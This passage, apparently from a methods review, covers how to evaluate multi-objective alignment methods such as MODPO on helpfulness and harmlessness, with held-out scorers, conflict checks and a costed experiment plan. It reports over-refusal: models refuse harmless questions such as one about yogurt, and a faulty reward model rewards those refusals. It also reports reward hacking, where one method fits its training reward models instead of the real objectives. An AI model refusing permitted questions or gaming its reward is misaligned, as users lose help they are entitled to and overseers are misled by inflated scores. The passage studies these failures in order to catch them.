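This measure needs no reference point, and it doesn't penalise loss weighting for using training weights that mean something different. Averaged over all weights, $U$ is 3.33 for front A and 3.20 for front B. B has the better model only when the weight on one of the objectives is between about 0.63 and 0.71, so most users would do better with A. However, the measure requires rewards on comparable scales, and it gives no credit for a compromise that no weighted sum selects. Reporting hypervolume as well helps with the second problem.

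### Scorers that took no part in training

A method can learn the quirks of the reward models it trains on, so at least one scorer should be new to every method. Lee and colleagues tested this for helpfulness and harmlessness by rescoring each method's existing answers with one new reward model per objective. On both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the front of Rewards-in-Context, which trains on target reward values, fell well inside those of the methods based on reinforcement learning. Rewards-in-Context had trained well under the original scorers, so Lee and colleagues conclude that it had fitted those reward models instead of the objectives behind them.

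The new scorers also revealed a fault in the original harmlessness reward model. On HH-RLHF, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training rewarded these refusals, while the new one penalised them. The fault affected every method that trained on that model, and using only the original scorer could have made a front full of needless refusals look like good performance. BeaverTails did not have this problem because its prompts are harmful and refusing is usually correct, so Lee and colleagues regard it as the cleaner held-out test.

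When two scorers disagree, someone has to read the answers to see which is wrong. A simple safeguard is to ask every model a few hundred harmless questions and report how often it refuses. The new scorer should also differ from the old one in training data and starting model. Otherwise the two may make the same mistakes, and their agreement would mean little. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a related result, that averaging several reward models removes independent errors but leaves shared ones. They also show that the damage from a faulty reward grows quickly as the KL penalty shrinks, so the held-out check matters most for the models furthest from the reference model.

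A fair comparison should report absolute scores as well as win rates, because a model could win every comparison and still be unsafe. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that an answer which opens with a refusal but then gives the harmful instructions might beat one that gives them straight away.

### Checking that the objectives conflict

If the objectives hardly conflict, every reasonable method may produce similar models, so a tie is weak evidence of how well the methods handle conflict. Lee and colleagues checked for conflict using answers from a model they had trained for neither objective. They counted how often two reward models ranked a pair of answers in the same order. At 100% the objectives always agree, at 50% they are unrelated, and at 0% they always disagree. The table also shows the rank correlation between the two sets of scores.

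| Data | Objectives | Same order | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.65 |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.66 |
| BeaverTails | Humour and helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.43 |
| HH-RLHF | Humour and helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.35 |
| Reddit TL;DR | Summary quality and faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.19 |
| Reddit TL;DR | Summary quality (second scorer) and faithfulness | 43.8% | −0.19 |

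Harmlessness and helpfulness conflict strongly on both dialogue datasets, so these datasets can separate good methods from bad ones. The objectives for the summaries are much closer to unrelated. With the second quality scorer, MAESTRO gave almost the same answers for all weights, and even MORLHF, which uses a separate model for each weight vector, produced only a short Pareto front.

The check is useful but crude. The last two rows are nearly identical, but MAESTRO collapsed to a single point only with the second quality scorer. Counting orderings ignores the size of the differences. Unrelated objectives can also still require a trade-off if the best answer on one is rarely the best on the other. The count should also compare only answers to the same prompt.

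A more informative check predicts the front before any training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' formula for the best achievable reward also works when one reward guides the training and another measures the result. It can therefore estimate how objective $i$ would fare if training were perfect for weights $w$. Sample answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to a prompt from the reference model, score them on every objective, and calculate

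$$\hat r_i(w)=\frac{\sum_{j} r_i(x,y_j)\,e^{r_w(x,y_j)/\beta}}{\sum_{j} e^{r_w(x,y_j)/\beta}},$$

where $r_w$ is the weighted sum of the rewards. Averaging over prompts and repeating for several weights gives a predicted front. If its points lie almost on top of one another, the dataset is a poor choice for the comparison. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt were typically enough, though small values of β need more because a few high-scoring answers then dominate the sums.

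### A worked plan

The following plan tests whether MODPO beats tuned loss weighting on helpfulness and harmlessness. It uses 8,000 training pairs, 1,500 validation prompts and 2,000 test prompts from BeaverTails, where the two objectives conflict and each pair is labelled for both. Every method trains the same starting model, which has about seven billion parameters, with LoRA.

Experimenters first tune each method by trying 24 combinations of β and learning rate. The methods are loss weighting, MODPO, summed labels and plain DPO on harmlessness, and the first three weight the objectives equally during tuning. Experimenters choose each method's learning rate on the validation prompts, then pick three values of β that give KL divergences on both sides of 10 nats, the budget for the main comparison.

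The main runs use five seeds. The two endpoints, plain DPO on each objective, are the same for MODPO and loss weighting, so each seed needs only one pair of endpoint models. The harmless endpoint also supplies MODPO's margin. Loss weighting, MODPO and summed labels are then each run at helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. BeaverTails has no numerical scores to sum, so the summed-labels baseline labels each pair using the weighted sum of the two endpoint models' implicit rewards. This gives it the same kind of reward information as MODPO, but without the margin.

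| Part | Calculation | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 4 methods × 24 settings | 96 |
| Shared endpoints | 2 objectives × 3 values of β × 5 seeds | 30 |
| Loss weighting | 4 weights × 3 values of β × 5 seeds | 60 |
| MODPO | 4 weights × 3 values of β × 5 seeds | 60 |
| Summed labels | 4 weights × 3 values of β × 5 seeds | 60 |
| DPO soups and prompting | No further training | 0 |
| Total | | 306 |

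At 4.0 GPU hours per run, the total is about 1,200 GPU hours. At Li's rate of $3 per hour, that comes to around $3,700, plus the cost of generating and scoring answers.

The primary measure is $U$ at 10 nats, averaged over seven user weights from 0.2 to 0.8. The validation prompts determine which model serves each user weight, and held-out reward models score that model's answers to the test prompts. Subtracting the starting model's average score on each objective and dividing by the standard deviation of its scores puts the two rewards on the same scale. Hypervolume, refusals of harmless questions and scores from the training reward models are secondary measures.

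Each seed gives one value for MODPO's lead over loss weighting. The two methods share endpoints within a seed, so the test should use the five differences rather than ten independent values. If the true lead is 1.7 times the standard deviation of these differences, a test with five seeds has an 80% chance of detecting it. A lead of one standard deviation would need ten seeds for the same chance. The choice of test prompts also adds some error. If the difference on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is about 0.02 with 2,000 prompts and 0.045 with 500.

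The plan should also set the smallest lead worth having before the main runs. A reasonable choice is 0.1, which would lift an average answer to about the 54th percentile of the starting model's answers. If the whole 95% interval for MODPO's lead is below 0.1, the result counts against MODPO, even if the lead is above zero. For example, five differences with an average of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.05 give an interval from −0.03 to 0.09, so a developer could use loss weighting without losing anything important. With a standard deviation of 0.12, the interval would run from −0.12 to 0.18, and the experiment would need more seeds to support a conclusion.

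Two other results would count against MODPO even if it clearly beat loss weighting on the primary measure. If summed labels did as well as MODPO, the advantage would come from the reward information and not from MODPO's margin. And if MODPO's models refused many more harmless questions, its lead would probably come from a fault in the harmlessness scorer like the one seen with the yogurt question.
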